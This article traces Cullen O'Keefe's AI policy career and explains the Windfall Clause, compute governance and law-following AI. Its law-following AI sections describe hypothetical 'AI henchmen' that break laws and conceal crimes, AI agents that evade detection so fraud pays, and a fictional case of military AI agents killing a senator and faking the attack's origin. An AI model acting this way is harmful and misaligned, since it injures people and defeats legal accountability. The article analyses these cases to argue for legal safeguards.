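# Cullen O'Keefe: from OpenAI policy research to the Institute for Law &amp; AI

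## Career and roles, 2019 to 2026: OpenAI, the 2024 departure and the Institute for Law &amp; AI

Cullen O'Keefe is an American lawyer who researches the law and policy of advanced artificial intelligence. He is Managing Director of Research at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, and heads its Legal Frontiers team. He previously held legal and policy posts at OpenAI for about four and a half years, until April 2024. He is best known for the Windfall Clause, a promise by AI companies to give away part of any extreme profits, and law-following AI, the requirement that AI agents refuse illegal orders. He developed both ideas with co-authors.

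AI governance is the study of the norms, institutions and policies that could steer AI for the better. Lawyers matter to it because an engineer can show that a model is dangerous, but a duty to act has to come from a statute, a contract, a company's charter or a court. Someone must then settle who owes the duty, when it begins and what happens to those who ignore it. Most of O'Keefe's work deals with such questions.

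### From Harvard to OpenAI

O'Keefe studied philosophy and evolutionary biology at the University of Michigan, then law at Harvard, where he earned his JD cum laude in May 2019. At Harvard he led two student groups focused on effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. In the summer of 2018 he interned at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He remains a GovAI research affiliate.

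O'Keefe joined OpenAI's Policy team as a research scientist in August 2019. Five months later he invited questions from readers of an effective altruism forum in a post titled *I'm Cullen O'Keefe, a Policy Researcher at OpenAI, AMA*. The subjects he said he was thinking about included law's relevance to AI policy and how to make sure that AGI benefits everyone. OpenAI uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. The Windfall Clause is one answer to the question of who would gain from it.

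His later titles at the company are less well documented. Lawfare's contributor biography, *Cullen O'Keefe*, mentions "various policy and legal roles", and LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* adds that he led a group called Policy Frontiers.

### What OpenAI's policy researchers did

The fullest account of the work comes from Miles Brundage, who ran OpenAI's Policy Research team and then its AGI Readiness team. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, written when he left in October 2024, Brundage said that some of his teams' work shaped the company's releases. They started the programme under which outside experts attack a model to find its faults, and they drove the first several "system cards", the reports on capabilities and risks that OpenAI publishes with its models. They also did research for publication on the social effects of language models, on AI agents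 and on regulation.

Policy Frontiers had a more speculative mandate. Rosie Campbell, who also led the team, wrote in the Roots of Progress Institute's *Rosie Campbell* that it tried to anticipate neglected policy issues, such as the governance of AI agents, AI's effect on how people come to know things, and the ethics of digital minds. Law-following AI, which O'Keefe went on to develop at LawAI, falls under the governance of agents.

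A company that pays people to write about how governments should regulate it has a conflict of interest. Brundage acknowledged this, saying he thought there had "been some bias" in his own analysis, that outsiders were right to question policy ideas from industry, and that the limits on what he could publish had become too much for him. The same conflict applies to O'Keefe's papers from these years, though he wrote the main ones with large groups drawn mostly from outside OpenAI.

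OpenAI broke up AGI Readiness when Brundage left and spread its staff among other teams. Campbell resigned soon afterwards, naming the team's dissolution as one of her reasons (PC Gamer, *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*). Some of the team's projects were to go to a new Mission Alignment team, but OpenAI disbanded that team in early 2026 and moved its seven employees elsewhere (Platformer, *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*). The closest thing to a successor is Strategic Futures, a team for frontier AI policy and internal governance. Dean Ball, who had helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policies, told Axios he had been hired to lead it (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026).

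### Two joint papers, on regulation and on computing power

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., July 2023) argued for regulating the most capable AI models before anyone had shown them to be dangerous. O'Keefe is one of six lead authors among the paper's 24, and one of three whom a note credits with a significant part in its writing, research and overall direction.

The paper is about "frontier AI models", which it defines as highly capable foundation models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to put public safety at severe risk. Developers train a foundation model on broad data and can adapt it to many tasks. Dangerous capabilities would include helping a non-expert make a new biological weapon and evading human control through deception. The authors chose "could" because many of the precautions they wanted have to come before anybody knows what a model can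 do.

They gave three reasons why such models are hard to regulate. Dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly and go undetected. Once a model is in wide use, its developer cannot reliably prevent harm. Models also spread quickly, for instance through open release, which lets users get around the safeguards. A rule that applied only at the moment of sale would therefore miss much of the risk, so they wanted intervention during development, at deployment and afterwards.

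The scheme they proposed had these parts:

- a process for writing safety standards and updating them quickly;
- registration and reporting duties, with protection for whistleblowers, so that regulators can see what developers are doing;
- means of enforcement, for which they considered a supervisory authority with power to punish violations, and licences for deploying frontier models and possibly for developing them.

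They also drafted a first set of standards. A developer would test a model for dangerous capabilities and controllability, let outside experts examine it, decide on release based on the assessed risk, and repeat the assessment when new information came in. The authors discussed licensing as an option and warned about overregulation. That warning deserves weight because the group included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and a licence that a large company can easily afford may keep a small one out.

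The paper's definition of frontier AI was too imprecise for use in a regulation, as its authors admitted. They suggested a very high threshold for training computation as an initial filter.

Parts of the programme soon had counterparts in official documents. By mid-2024, *From Principles to Rules* (2024) had cited the paper as an overview of possible requirements, alongside British government guidance, the European Union's AI Act and President Biden's Executive Order 14110. These citations show that such ideas were circulating widely, but not that the paper caused any of the measures. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. American pressure for regulation has since moved largely to the states, and Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) described bipartisan efforts intensifying across the country in September 2026.

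The US government can also act against a frontier model without a licensing law. The Next Web (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, to pull its newest models over export rules. O'Keefe has continued to write about outside scrutiny, and his publications at LawAI include a February 2026 article on third-party auditing of frontier AI.

In February 2024, Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that governments could govern AI through "compute", the processing power used to train and run models. O'Keefe was one of its eight primary authors, out of nineteen in total. The paper lists his affiliations as OpenAI, which he left two months later, and LawAI.

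The argument starts from what an AI developer needs: data, algorithms and compute. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects, which makes them easier to regulate. Training a leading model is hard to hide because it takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw a great deal of power. Sellers can refuse to supply chips to a given buyer, and chips can be counted and their output measured. A handful of firms dominate key steps of the supply chain, so a regulator has few companies to watch.

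Sastry and colleagues concluded from this that governments could use compute in three ways. They could *see* more, for example by requiring cloud providers to report large training runs or by keeping an international register of AI chips. They could *allocate* compute, directing it to beneficial projects or changing the overall pace of progress. And they could *enforce* rules, including through the hardware itself. One mechanism would physically limit how many chips can work together, and another would require several parties to consent before a risky training run could go ahead. The authors differed widely over which of these would be desirable at all, so none of them counts as O'Keefe's recommendation.

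They warned that monitoring compute can expose private data and trade secrets, and that control over compute concentrates power in whoever holds it. Compute controls may also stop working as better algorithms and chips let developers reach the same capability with less hardware. Small specialised models can be dangerous without needing much compute at all. They therefore proposed leaving small-scale computing alone, using compute controls only where a risk justifies acting in advance, and periodically reviewing the list of controlled technology.

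Eight months after publication, Brundage, another of the primary authors, found little progress. He judged the part of the American government that oversees chip exports to be severely understaffed and underfunded. He saw hardly any serious discussion of where compute policy was heading, beyond occasional tightening of export controls and a requirement that companies report large data centres and training runs. That requirement came from Executive Order 14110 and lost its basis when Trump revoked the order.

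### The departure in April 2024

O'Keefe left OpenAI in April 2024. The departure was reported in the press a month later, when Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. They had led Superalignment, the OpenAI team responsible for keeping future superhuman systems under control, and Leike publicly accused the company of neglecting safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months*, which relied on reporting by Vox, named O'Keefe as one of the seven. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Staffers Responsible for Safety Are Jumping Ship* also included O'Keefe in a running list of "notable AI safety advocates" who had left.

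It is debatable whether he belonged on such lists. In *OpenAI Exodus*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz removed him from the list of safety researchers because he had worked on policy and law, and noted that he had left to become LawAI's Director of Research.

Gizmodo also noted that his name was missing from a copy of the staff letter demanding the return of Sam Altman, the chief executive whom OpenAI's board dismissed in November 2023. This is weak evidence that he didn't sign, because the copy had 702 signatures and about 738 of the company's 770 employees eventually signed. Roughly half of those missing from the copy therefore added their names later, and O'Keefe may have been among them.

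Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, drew the boldest conclusion in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024). He reasoned that OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world to work on AI risk, so people who took the risk seriously, including O'Keefe, would leave only if the company had clearly abandoned its commitment to safety. The premise that OpenAI was the best place to work is plausible for an engineer who needs access to the newest models, but much weaker for a lawyer. Brundage, who urged many people to work at OpenAI, still thought that some policy research is better done outside the company, and that this is true more often of policy than of technical safety and security.

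O'Keefe said little about his departure from OpenAI. Gizmodo quoted him as writing that he was still pursuing "safe and beneficial AGI, but now in an independent role". None of these accounts includes his reason for leaving. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit the same month, said he had lost trust in OpenAI's leadership. Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI*, however, that Kokotajlo could not speak to the reasoning behind all the resignations.

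A non-disparagement agreement does not seem to explain the gap. OpenAI had been asking departing employees to agree never to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing their equity. O'Keefe has said he is "not under any non-disparagement obligations to OpenAI". *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* counts him among seven people who have publicly said they are free of the terms, and leaves open whether he refused to sign or never received the agreement. On May 23, 2024, after a public outcry, OpenAI began releasing most of its former employees from the agreements, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

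### The Institute for Law & AI

O'Keefe and Jonas Freund had helped Christoph Winter and Eric Martínez launch LawAI at Harvard Law School in 2019 as the Legal Priorities Project. GovAI's *Cullen O'Keefe* lists him as a founding advisor and board member. The project looked for areas where legal research could do the most good, and considered subjects ranging from pandemic preparedness to the design of institutions. Its members came to believe that AI was the most important legal challenge of their time, so they dropped the other subjects and renamed the project.

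Winter, an assistant professor of law and AI at the University of Cambridge, directs the institute. Its main offices are in Washington and Cambridge, England, and it describes itself as independent and nonpartisan. It advises lawmakers, regulators, other think tanks and companies. It also trains lawyers through research fellowships, whose alumni have gone on to work for the American government, the EU's AI Office and the leading AI companies.

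Two of LawAI's three teams work on current or forthcoming law. One analyses American AI policy as it develops, and the other works on the EU AI Act, chiefly the rules for general-purpose models and their enforcement. LawAI says its European work has "significantly shaped" how the EU puts its rules into practice.

O'Keefe's team, Legal Frontiers, focuses on longer-term questions. It developed law-following AI and Chips for Peace, a plan for international cooperation on AI. Like Policy Frontiers at OpenAI, its role is to work on questions before legislators have to answer them. O'Keefe joined LawAI's staff as Director of Research. LawAI's page *Cullen O'Keefe*, which lists publications up to November 2026, now gives his title as Managing Director of Research.

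O'Keefe also writes *Jural Networks*, a Substack newsletter about the law, policy and ethics of advanced AI. He labels its contents personal views, so they are not positions of the institute.

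## The Windfall Clause, 2019 to 2026: a promise to share extreme AI profits

The Windfall Clause was a research proposal from GovAI in Oxford, not an OpenAI policy, although O'Keefe gave an OpenAI email address when he published it and OpenAI was one of its five funders. O'Keefe was one of six authors. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) developed an idea that philosopher Nick Bostrom had raised in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A shorter version, also called *The Windfall Clause* (2019), came out a month before the January 2020 report.

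A company that signs the clause binds itself to donate part of its profits if they ever reach an unprecedented scale. The authors imagined a future in which AI does most work better than people can and a few companies collect the income. They thought this unlikely but worth preparing for. They proposed the clause but were "not very confident that, all things considered, it ought to be adopted".

They argue that a company has reason to sign because it would gain goodwill immediately but pay only if it became enormously rich. That goodwill could make recruitment easier, customers friendlier, and governments less inclined to tax or seize its assets. They found a precedent in Union Minière, the Belgian company that mined uranium in the Congo for the first atomic bombs. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a large sum for social welfare. The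 governor declined because accepting would have drawn attention to the size of the company's profits.

The authors left open who should receive the money. They sketched a fund in which experts pick cost-effective welfare projects, a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary, and a body that would apply AI to the United Nations' development goals.

### How much a company would owe

The Windfall Function sets how much a company pays. It works like a progressive income tax, but its brackets are defined as shares of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Each rate applies only to the annual pre-tax profits inside its bracket. In the main example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when GWP is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

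| Profits as a share of GWP | Rate | Profits in this bracket | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2.412 trillion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2.32 trillion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | none | $0 |
| **Total** | | **$5 trillion** | **$488.12 billion** |

The company would give away just under 10% of its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues offered these rates as an illustration and expected experts to revise them. But they deliberately tied the brackets to GWP so that an ordinary profit in a much larger economy would not count as a windfall. They chose the 1% rate, about what a typical Fortune 500 company already gives to charity, to get signatories used to paying while little is at stake. Those early payments would also help show a court that the signatories meant to be bound.

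In 2018, only Saudi Aramco would have owed anything under the clause. Its profits of about $111 billion were 0.13% of GWP, so it would have owed about $250 million. Apple, the most profitable technology company, earned about 0.07% of GWP. The profits of the largest American technology companies have since grown to around 0.1% of GWP, where they would owe a token sum. The 20% rate is still remote. At 2018's GWP, it would have applied only to profits above $858 billion, nearly eight times what Aramco earned.

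### Whether directors may sign

Company directors must act in the interests of the corporation, so a promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars needs a legal defence. *The Windfall Clause* concentrates on Delaware, the legal home of many large American corporations. Courts there apply the business judgment rule, under which they defer to directors' decisions even when the benefit to the company is intangible or uncertain. They also require donations to be "reasonable", using the federal limit on tax-deductible corporate gifts, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. In *Sullivan v. Hammer*, the only Delaware case on the point, the court upheld museum gifts that the parties valued at anywhere from 7% to 17% of the company's net income.

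Under the illustrative rates, a company would owe more than 10% of its profits once they exceed roughly 1.9% of GWP. A shareholder could call a payment that large unreasonable. O'Keefe and colleagues answered that a court should judge the cost at the time the directors made the promise. That cost is the payment multiplied by the small chance of ever owing it, then discounted because it lies far in the future.

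They compared the clause to stock options. In 2005 Facebook, valued earlier that year at $100 million, granted options to Mark Zuckerberg, who exercised them in 2012 and 2013 for more than $5.3 billion before tax. The grant was probably ordinary pay in 2005, though it looks absurd judged by the result. The analogy is sound on timing but weaker as an account of the clause's purpose, because options reward someone for making the company more valuable, while a donation benefits shareholders only through goodwill. The defence therefore works only if that goodwill is real.

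The authors also estimated the expected cost at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. They assumed a 1% chance that the company earns the $5 trillion in 2060 and then owes $488.12 billion every year forever, and they discounted future payments at 10% a year.

The paper's calculation mistakenly multiplies by 0.9 for each year of waiting, whereas discounting at 10% means dividing by 1.1. Multiplying by 0.9 amounts to a rate of about 11.1%, and the difference compounds over 41 years. With the standard method, the commitment is worth $107.9 billion if the windfall is certain and about $1.08 billion if it has a 1% chance.

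The legal argument still holds after this correction, because a large company's directors could defend an expected cost of a billion dollars. The argument is much more sensitive to the other assumptions. If the chance of a windfall is 10%, the expected cost is $10.8 billion. If the chance stays at 1% but the same payments begin in ten years instead of 41, the expected cost is $20.7 billion. The promise was cheap for a company that considered a windfall unlikely and decades away, but it becomes more expensive as the prospect gets closer. The authors expected this and called the project time-sensitive.

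They were less worried about lawsuits filed long after signing. Delaware courts generally allow about three years to bring a claim that directors breached their duties. That period would start at signing, so a shareholder who waited for the windfall before suing would probably be too late.

### Loopholes and weak remedies

A company facing a bill of this size would look for ways to avoid paying, and O'Keefe and colleagues blocked the obvious ones. The clause would count the profits of subsidiaries, so moving money within a corporate group would not reduce the bill. The company could not pay out the money as dividends first, because dividends can come only from what remains after it has accounted for its debts, including this one. If it sold its AI to a firm that had not signed, the sale price would count as profit.

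Jan Leike, later co-head of OpenAI's Superalignment team, doubted that any such list could be long enough. O'Keefe published Leike's 2020 critique, with his permission, as *Jan Leike: On the windfall clause* (2022). Leike reasoned that a company with $11 trillion in annual profits could rationally spend up to $10 trillion to escape the clause for a single year. The drafters would have to finish their work before there was any windfall to fund it, and even if they had $10 million, the company could outspend them a million to one.

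Leike looked for precedents and found nothing close. In the "McLibel" case, McDonald's sued two campaigners who had about £30,000 to spend over ten years. The company reportedly spent several million dollars, which is less than a thousand times as much. He concluded that nobody knows whether the legal system would hold up under a mismatch a thousand times greater.

The ratio overstates the problem because it compares one side's drafting budget with the other's litigation budget. Once the windfall arrives, its intended recipients also have trillions at stake. Leike acknowledged this in a footnote, crediting the AI researcher Richard Ngo, but added that the recipients would have to raise the money. Another commenter pointed out that extra spending on lawyers brings diminishing returns.

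O'Keefe replied in the comments that he was "not very sold" on the critique. He thought the worst arrangement would leave a vast number of individuals to sue separately. He preferred one or a few recipients, who would have a strong reason to enforce the contract, and a term making the company pay their legal fees. He also suggested turning the right to payment into a tradable security and borrowing protections from loan agreements, such as rules on accounting and on where the company may be based. Even so, he credited Leike's critique with helping to inspire his thinking on law-following AI.

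Even a well-funded recipient needs a court that will grant an adequate remedy. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, part of a law student's unfinished series on the clause in common-law countries, identifies weak remedies as the most serious problem under English law. The danger is greatest before the windfall, when a company might breach the agreement by selling a promising AI system to an outside buyer. English courts award damages for lost chances, but not for those they regard as "remote speculation", and a judge may well put a future share of world output in that category. The court could instead order the company to perform the contract, but it will usually refuse if damages seem adequate, if the promise was a pure gift, or if the order would make the company break a contract with a buyer who acted in good faith.

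The company would then have to choose between paying in full and breaking its promise, which might let it pay less or nothing. When breaking a contract is more profitable than keeping it, lawyers call this "efficient breach". Drafters could reduce the temptation by giving the company something in return for its promise, by having it promise a special class of shares instead of cash, or by letting a panel of experts set the damages. None of these would fully solve the problem. A company would press for sceptics on the panel, and an English court might strike out very large agreed damages as a penalty.

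The objection is much weaker once a company has booked windfall profits, because the amount it owes can then be calculated. But it does expose a gap in the authors' answer about asset sales. They assumed that no sensible company would sell its technology for less than it was worth, but shareholders who could keep a stake in the buyer might welcome a low price.

### Would the clause calm a race or feed it?

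If companies cut corners on safety to be first, a smaller prize for winning should make them more careful. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Bova, Müller and Harack tested this idea with a mathematical model of an AI race.

Each company in the model has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so its score is capability minus safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave everyone with nothing. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* ("enmity") is how much a company minds a rival winning. At *e* = 1, it minds this as much as a disaster.

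When the companies know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses only as much safety as its lead allows. With a lead of Δ and enmity *e* between the companies, that level is Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. If the winner must donate a share *τ* of the prize, losing hurts less, because part of the prize goes to causes the losers also value. Enmity falls to *e*(1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τd*), where *d* measures how much the companies dislike those causes, on the same scale as *e*. The leader's safety level rises accordingly.

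With a lead of 0.2, *e* at 0.5 and *d* at 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.40 if there is no clause. The level rises to 0.72 if the leader must donate half the prize, but only to 0.44 if it must donate a tenth, which is roughly what the company in the $5 trillion example would pay. Most of the benefit that Bova and colleagues found comes from pledges far larger than O'Keefe's illustrative rates.

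They also asked whether companies would want to join. With two companies, *e* at 0.5 and a moderately dangerous race, even pledging the whole prize leaves both better off if *d* is at most about 0.4. Joining becomes more attractive as the race gets more dangerous, for instance when more companies compete. Companies rarely want to leave once they learn who is ahead.

These results depend on every competitor signing, because in the model the clause takes effect only once all have joined. Signatories therefore need not worry that investors will leave them for a rival without the obligation. But recruiting every competitor may create legal problems. *England & Wales & Windfalls* warns of a small risk that British regulators would treat a public campaign among competitors as an unlawful understanding, and advises signatories not to advertise loudly. Keeping quiet, however, would lose them much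 of the goodwill that gave them a reason to sign.

The model also uses the same value of *d* for the winner and the losers, which critics of the clause dispute. They fear that the winning company's chief executive would end up choosing the good causes. Money that would have gone to many shareholders, including rival executives with ordinary investments, would become one person's political fund. The winner would then value the donations highly and the losers might detest them, so the clause would raise the stakes of the race. An independent recipient, fixed in advance and the same for every company, would meet most of this objection. The three bodies that O'Keefe and his co-authors sketched would all be separate from the company, but a signatory would have to agree to one of them in a binding contract.

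### Why not tax the profits?

O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that a tax has more democratic legitimacy than a private promise and that a state has stronger means of collecting it, and they said the clause should not replace taxation. They argued for having both mainly because the country that hosts a windfall company would tax it and spend the money mostly on its own citizens, while the clause could benefit people everywhere. They also thought a voluntary promise would be easier to obtain in the near term than a global tax, and easier to obtain before a company grows rich enough to lobby against one. *Democratising AI* (2023) likewise treats the clause as a middle option in case taxes fall short.

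The Windfall Function counts profits before tax, so a 50% donation on top of a high windfall tax could take all of each additional dollar a company earns. The authors tentatively suggested that an appropriate tax should replace the donation. An independent body would decide which taxes qualify, accepting a well-designed global tax but not a poorly designed national one. This body would have great power over both companies and governments, and nobody has worked out who would appoint it.

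### The position in late 2026

No company appears to have signed the Windfall Clause. The closest real example was OpenAI's "capped-profit" structure of 2019, which the paper cited as a precedent. The first investors could earn at most a hundred times their investment, and anything above the caps belonged to OpenAI's nonprofit parent. OpenAI dropped the caps in October 2025, when it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received roughly a quarter of the ordinary shares. It gains from any growth in the company's value but no longer has a claim to all returns above the caps.

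OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft contained another promise about the far future, that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) recorded in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that this promise also appeared to have ended, in April 2026. Leike had worried that companies might go to court to escape such commitments. OpenAI and Microsoft instead renegotiated before the commitments came due, which suggests that a Windfall Clause would need a recipient with no reason to release the company.

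Newer plans mostly involve shares. In October 2026 Anthropic said it would commit 5% of its stock to a Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval, as Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. At the company's valuation of close to $1 trillion earlier in the year, the stake would be worth nearly $50 billion. O'Keefe and his co-authors had considered a version of the clause that paid in shares, but only after profits passed a threshold. Anthropic's commitment has no threshold, and once the fund holds the shares, the company has no future payment to evade. But the fund is an entity within the company, and Anthropic has said little about who will benefit or who will decide, so the objection about executives' control applies here too.

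Other proposals would give the government a stake in AI companies. OpenAI has reportedly offered 1% to 5% of its equity to start a national wealth fund, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. President Trump has shown interest in such stakes, as Hale (2026) described in *'It would make 'em rich'*. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of each major AI company, a portfolio he values at $7 trillion. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects that Silicon Valley companies are very different from the industries that usually finance sovereign wealth funds. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to become profitable. O'Keefe and his co-authors also listed protection from hostile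 governments among the reasons for companies to sign the Windfall Clause.

These plans share the clause's aim but may not descend from it. They also differ in whom they would help. A government stake would mainly benefit Americans. So would Elon Musk's promise of one SpaceX share for every child in the country, reported in The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). Anthropic has not said whether its fund will spend abroad.

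## Law-following AI and liability, 2022 to 2026: should AI agents have legal duties of their own?

Leike had warned that a company could use its wealth to overwhelm the courts and escape the Windfall Clause. An AI system might defeat the courts by other means, such as destroying evidence or bribing a judge. O'Keefe addressed this problem in four posts on AI safety and effective altruism forums between April and August 2022. He was working at OpenAI, but he noted on *Law-Following AI*, the page that collects the posts, that he wrote them in a personal capacity.

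Most alignment researchers at the time were pursuing "intent alignment", getting an AI system to do what its user wants. O'Keefe pointed out that a system perfectly aligned in this sense would often break the law if that helped its user. He proposed law-following AI (LFAI), a system that obeys a defined set of rules whether or not its user wants it to. When unsure, it would consult a "Counselor", either a human lawyer or another AI system. The Counselor would estimate how a fair tribunal that knew all the facts would rule, so the system would gain nothing by hiding them.

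The third post applied the idea to agreements between states. Two countries racing to build AGI might agree to stop racing and share the gains, but neither could trust the promise if the other's AI would help it cheat. *Treaty-Following AI*, a later offshoot of *Law-Following AI*, proposes agents that follow instructions unless doing so would breach a chosen treaty.

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter, developed the posts into an article for the *Fordham Law Review*. Ramakrishnan teaches at Yale Law School, and Tay and Winter work at LawAI. In 2022 O'Keefe had assumed, for the purpose of designing a system, that laws apply to an AI as they would to a human. The article proposes changing the law to make that true. Its main concern is AI agents that do the work of government officials, whereas the posts were mainly concerned with superintelligence.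 The article is also more favorable to liability, which O'Keefe had largely dismissed in 2022.

### Why loyalty is not enough

The article starts with a loyal agent, which consistently acts for its principal's benefit and follows the principal's instructions. Its developer still has to decide what it will do when breaking the law would help the principal. A law-following agent refuses, while an "AI henchman" goes ahead if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. A henchman would still obey any law that was too risky to break, just as a drug smuggler has good reason to obey the speed limit.

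AI henchmen would suit criminals better than human accomplices do. They would not testify in exchange for a lighter sentence, and their owners could erase their memories. They could also hide a crime from their principal, who could then plausibly deny knowing about it. O'Keefe and his co-authors also expect some demand from ordinary people, who might not mind an agent that cuts a few legal corners for them.

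Aligning agents better with their users would not solve this. Developers cannot yet reliably make agents do what users intend, so an agent may break the law even when its user wants to follow it. If developers could do so, agents would also reliably obey users who told them to break the law.

A developer could add its own moral limits, but users may not accept its values. In 2024 Google's Gemini produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943, and critics accused the company of building its politics into the product. O'Keefe and colleagues consider the law a more legitimate limit because elected legislatures make it. The law also has recognised written sources, and courts can settle disagreements about what it means.

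Earlier scholars had mostly assumed that programmers would have to translate each legal rule into code, but language models can read the rules as written. On LegalBench, a test of legal reasoning, GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2% of the time, although models recalled the rules only 59.2% of the time. Recall matters less for an agent that can look up the statute. Scores have also risen, according to *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), the record of a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge, England. GPT-5 did almost 20 percentage points better on LegalBench than GPT-3.5. On law school exams, GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in 2022, and OpenAI's o3 later earned several A+ grades.

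### Duties without rights

An agent can follow the law only if some law applies to it. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, conceded that no law currently applies to AI agents, so telling them to follow the law is "a bit like saying 'cows should follow the law'". The law imposes duties on persons, and he does not want to make AI agents persons.

The Fordham article's solution is a new category, the "legal actor", on which the law imposes duties whether or not it has any rights. The law already separates the two in the opposite case, giving young children and comatose patients rights but few duties because they cannot reason about the law and adjust their behaviour to it, whereas an AI agent can. In the article's example, nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could tell that a murder was coming and retract its blade, the law could reasonably require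 it to.

O'Keefe and his coauthors acknowledge that the law once gave enslaved people duties and no rights, an ugly precedent that they firmly reject as a model. They also wonder whether society could keep withholding rights from AI agents that had become important to the economy.

Developers and users would have their own duty, alongside the agent's, to make sure that their agents follow the law, and the authors want them to meet it through design. They compare agents to corporations. States charter companies only for lawful purposes, and directors who deliberately make a company break the law breach their own duties to it. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects agents to become subjects of law in practice simply because they will make consequential decisions.

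### An order to kill a senator

One of the article's two fictional cases is set in 2032. President Palmer is losing to Senator Stephens in several swing states, but polls show her doing much better against his running mate. She secretly orders "Cyber SEAL Team Six", a group of military AI agents, to assassinate him. The agents study his travel plans and find that he will cross the Mackinac Bridge in Michigan in a self-driving bus. They hack the bus and steer it off the bridge, killing everyone on board. To hide their role, they imitate the coding style of known foreign hackers.

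The killing is murder, and a human soldier would have a duty to refuse the order and reason to fear prison for obeying it. The agents have no such duty or fear, and it may be impossible to punish the president afterwards. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave presidents absolute immunity from prosecution for acts within their exclusive constitutional powers. Lawyers dispute whether this covers an order to assassinate a rival, but in this scenario the president only has to think it might.

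A law-following agent would refuse at once, since it takes little legal skill to recognise this order as murder. The case becomes harder if the president first gets the Justice Department to declare Stephens a lawful military target. Presidents can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, and O'Keefe and his co-authors leave open whether Congress may require agents that would sometimes reject those interpretations. A president planning a crime would have good reason to obtain such an opinion first, so how well law-following agents protect against a president depends heavily on whether Congress has this power.

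### What liability can do

The obvious alternative to giving AI agents legal duties is to make the people behind an agent pay for the harm it does. Employers already pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, under a rule called vicarious liability or *respondeat superior*, and several scholars want to extend it to AI. O'Keefe, posting as "Cullen", argued against relying on it in *Law-Following AI 4: Don't Rely on Vicarious Liability* (2022). For the rule to influence an agent, the agent must work out whether an action is illegal and then estimate what the action would cost its principal. O'Keefe thought it simpler and safer for the agent to decide based on whether the action is illegal, because estimating the cost rewards the agent for not getting caught.

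Suppose a fraud would earn the principal $200,000 and a court would award $2.5 million if the victims found out. With a 10% chance of discovery, the expected cost is $250,000, and a calculating agent would not commit the fraud. If the agent can halve the chance of discovery, the expected cost falls to $125,000 and the fraud becomes profitable. Larger damages would deter it again, but they would also make concealment more valuable.

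Another gap in vicarious liability is that it applies only if the employee has committed a tort, a civil wrong such as negligence or fraud. An AI agent that owes no duties cannot commit a tort, so its principal cannot be vicariously liable for its conduct, though the principal may still be liable for its own carelessness. Scholars who want vicarious liability for AI therefore need a basis for treating the agent's conduct as wrongful, and giving agents legal duties would provide one.

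The article illustrates the gap with a prison warden who punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note to stop his medicine, which permanently damages his eyesight. If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue him for violating his constitutional rights, and the state will probably cover the damages. If the warden is an AI agent, the prisoner cannot sue it, because the civil rights statute applies only to a "person". He also cannot sue the medical staff, whom the agent deceived, or the state, which is immune in the example. Because the warden is not liable, the state has no damages to cover, and the prisoner receives no compensation.

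By 2025 O'Keefe saw liability as a useful complement to law-following AI, having earlier treated it as a rival. He and his co-authors do not want law-following AI to change the existing rules on harm from AI agents. They still doubt that liability is enough where the stakes are high, because victims may not detect the wrongdoing or be able to prove what caused their injury, companies may lack the money to pay, and immunity protects governments and their officials.

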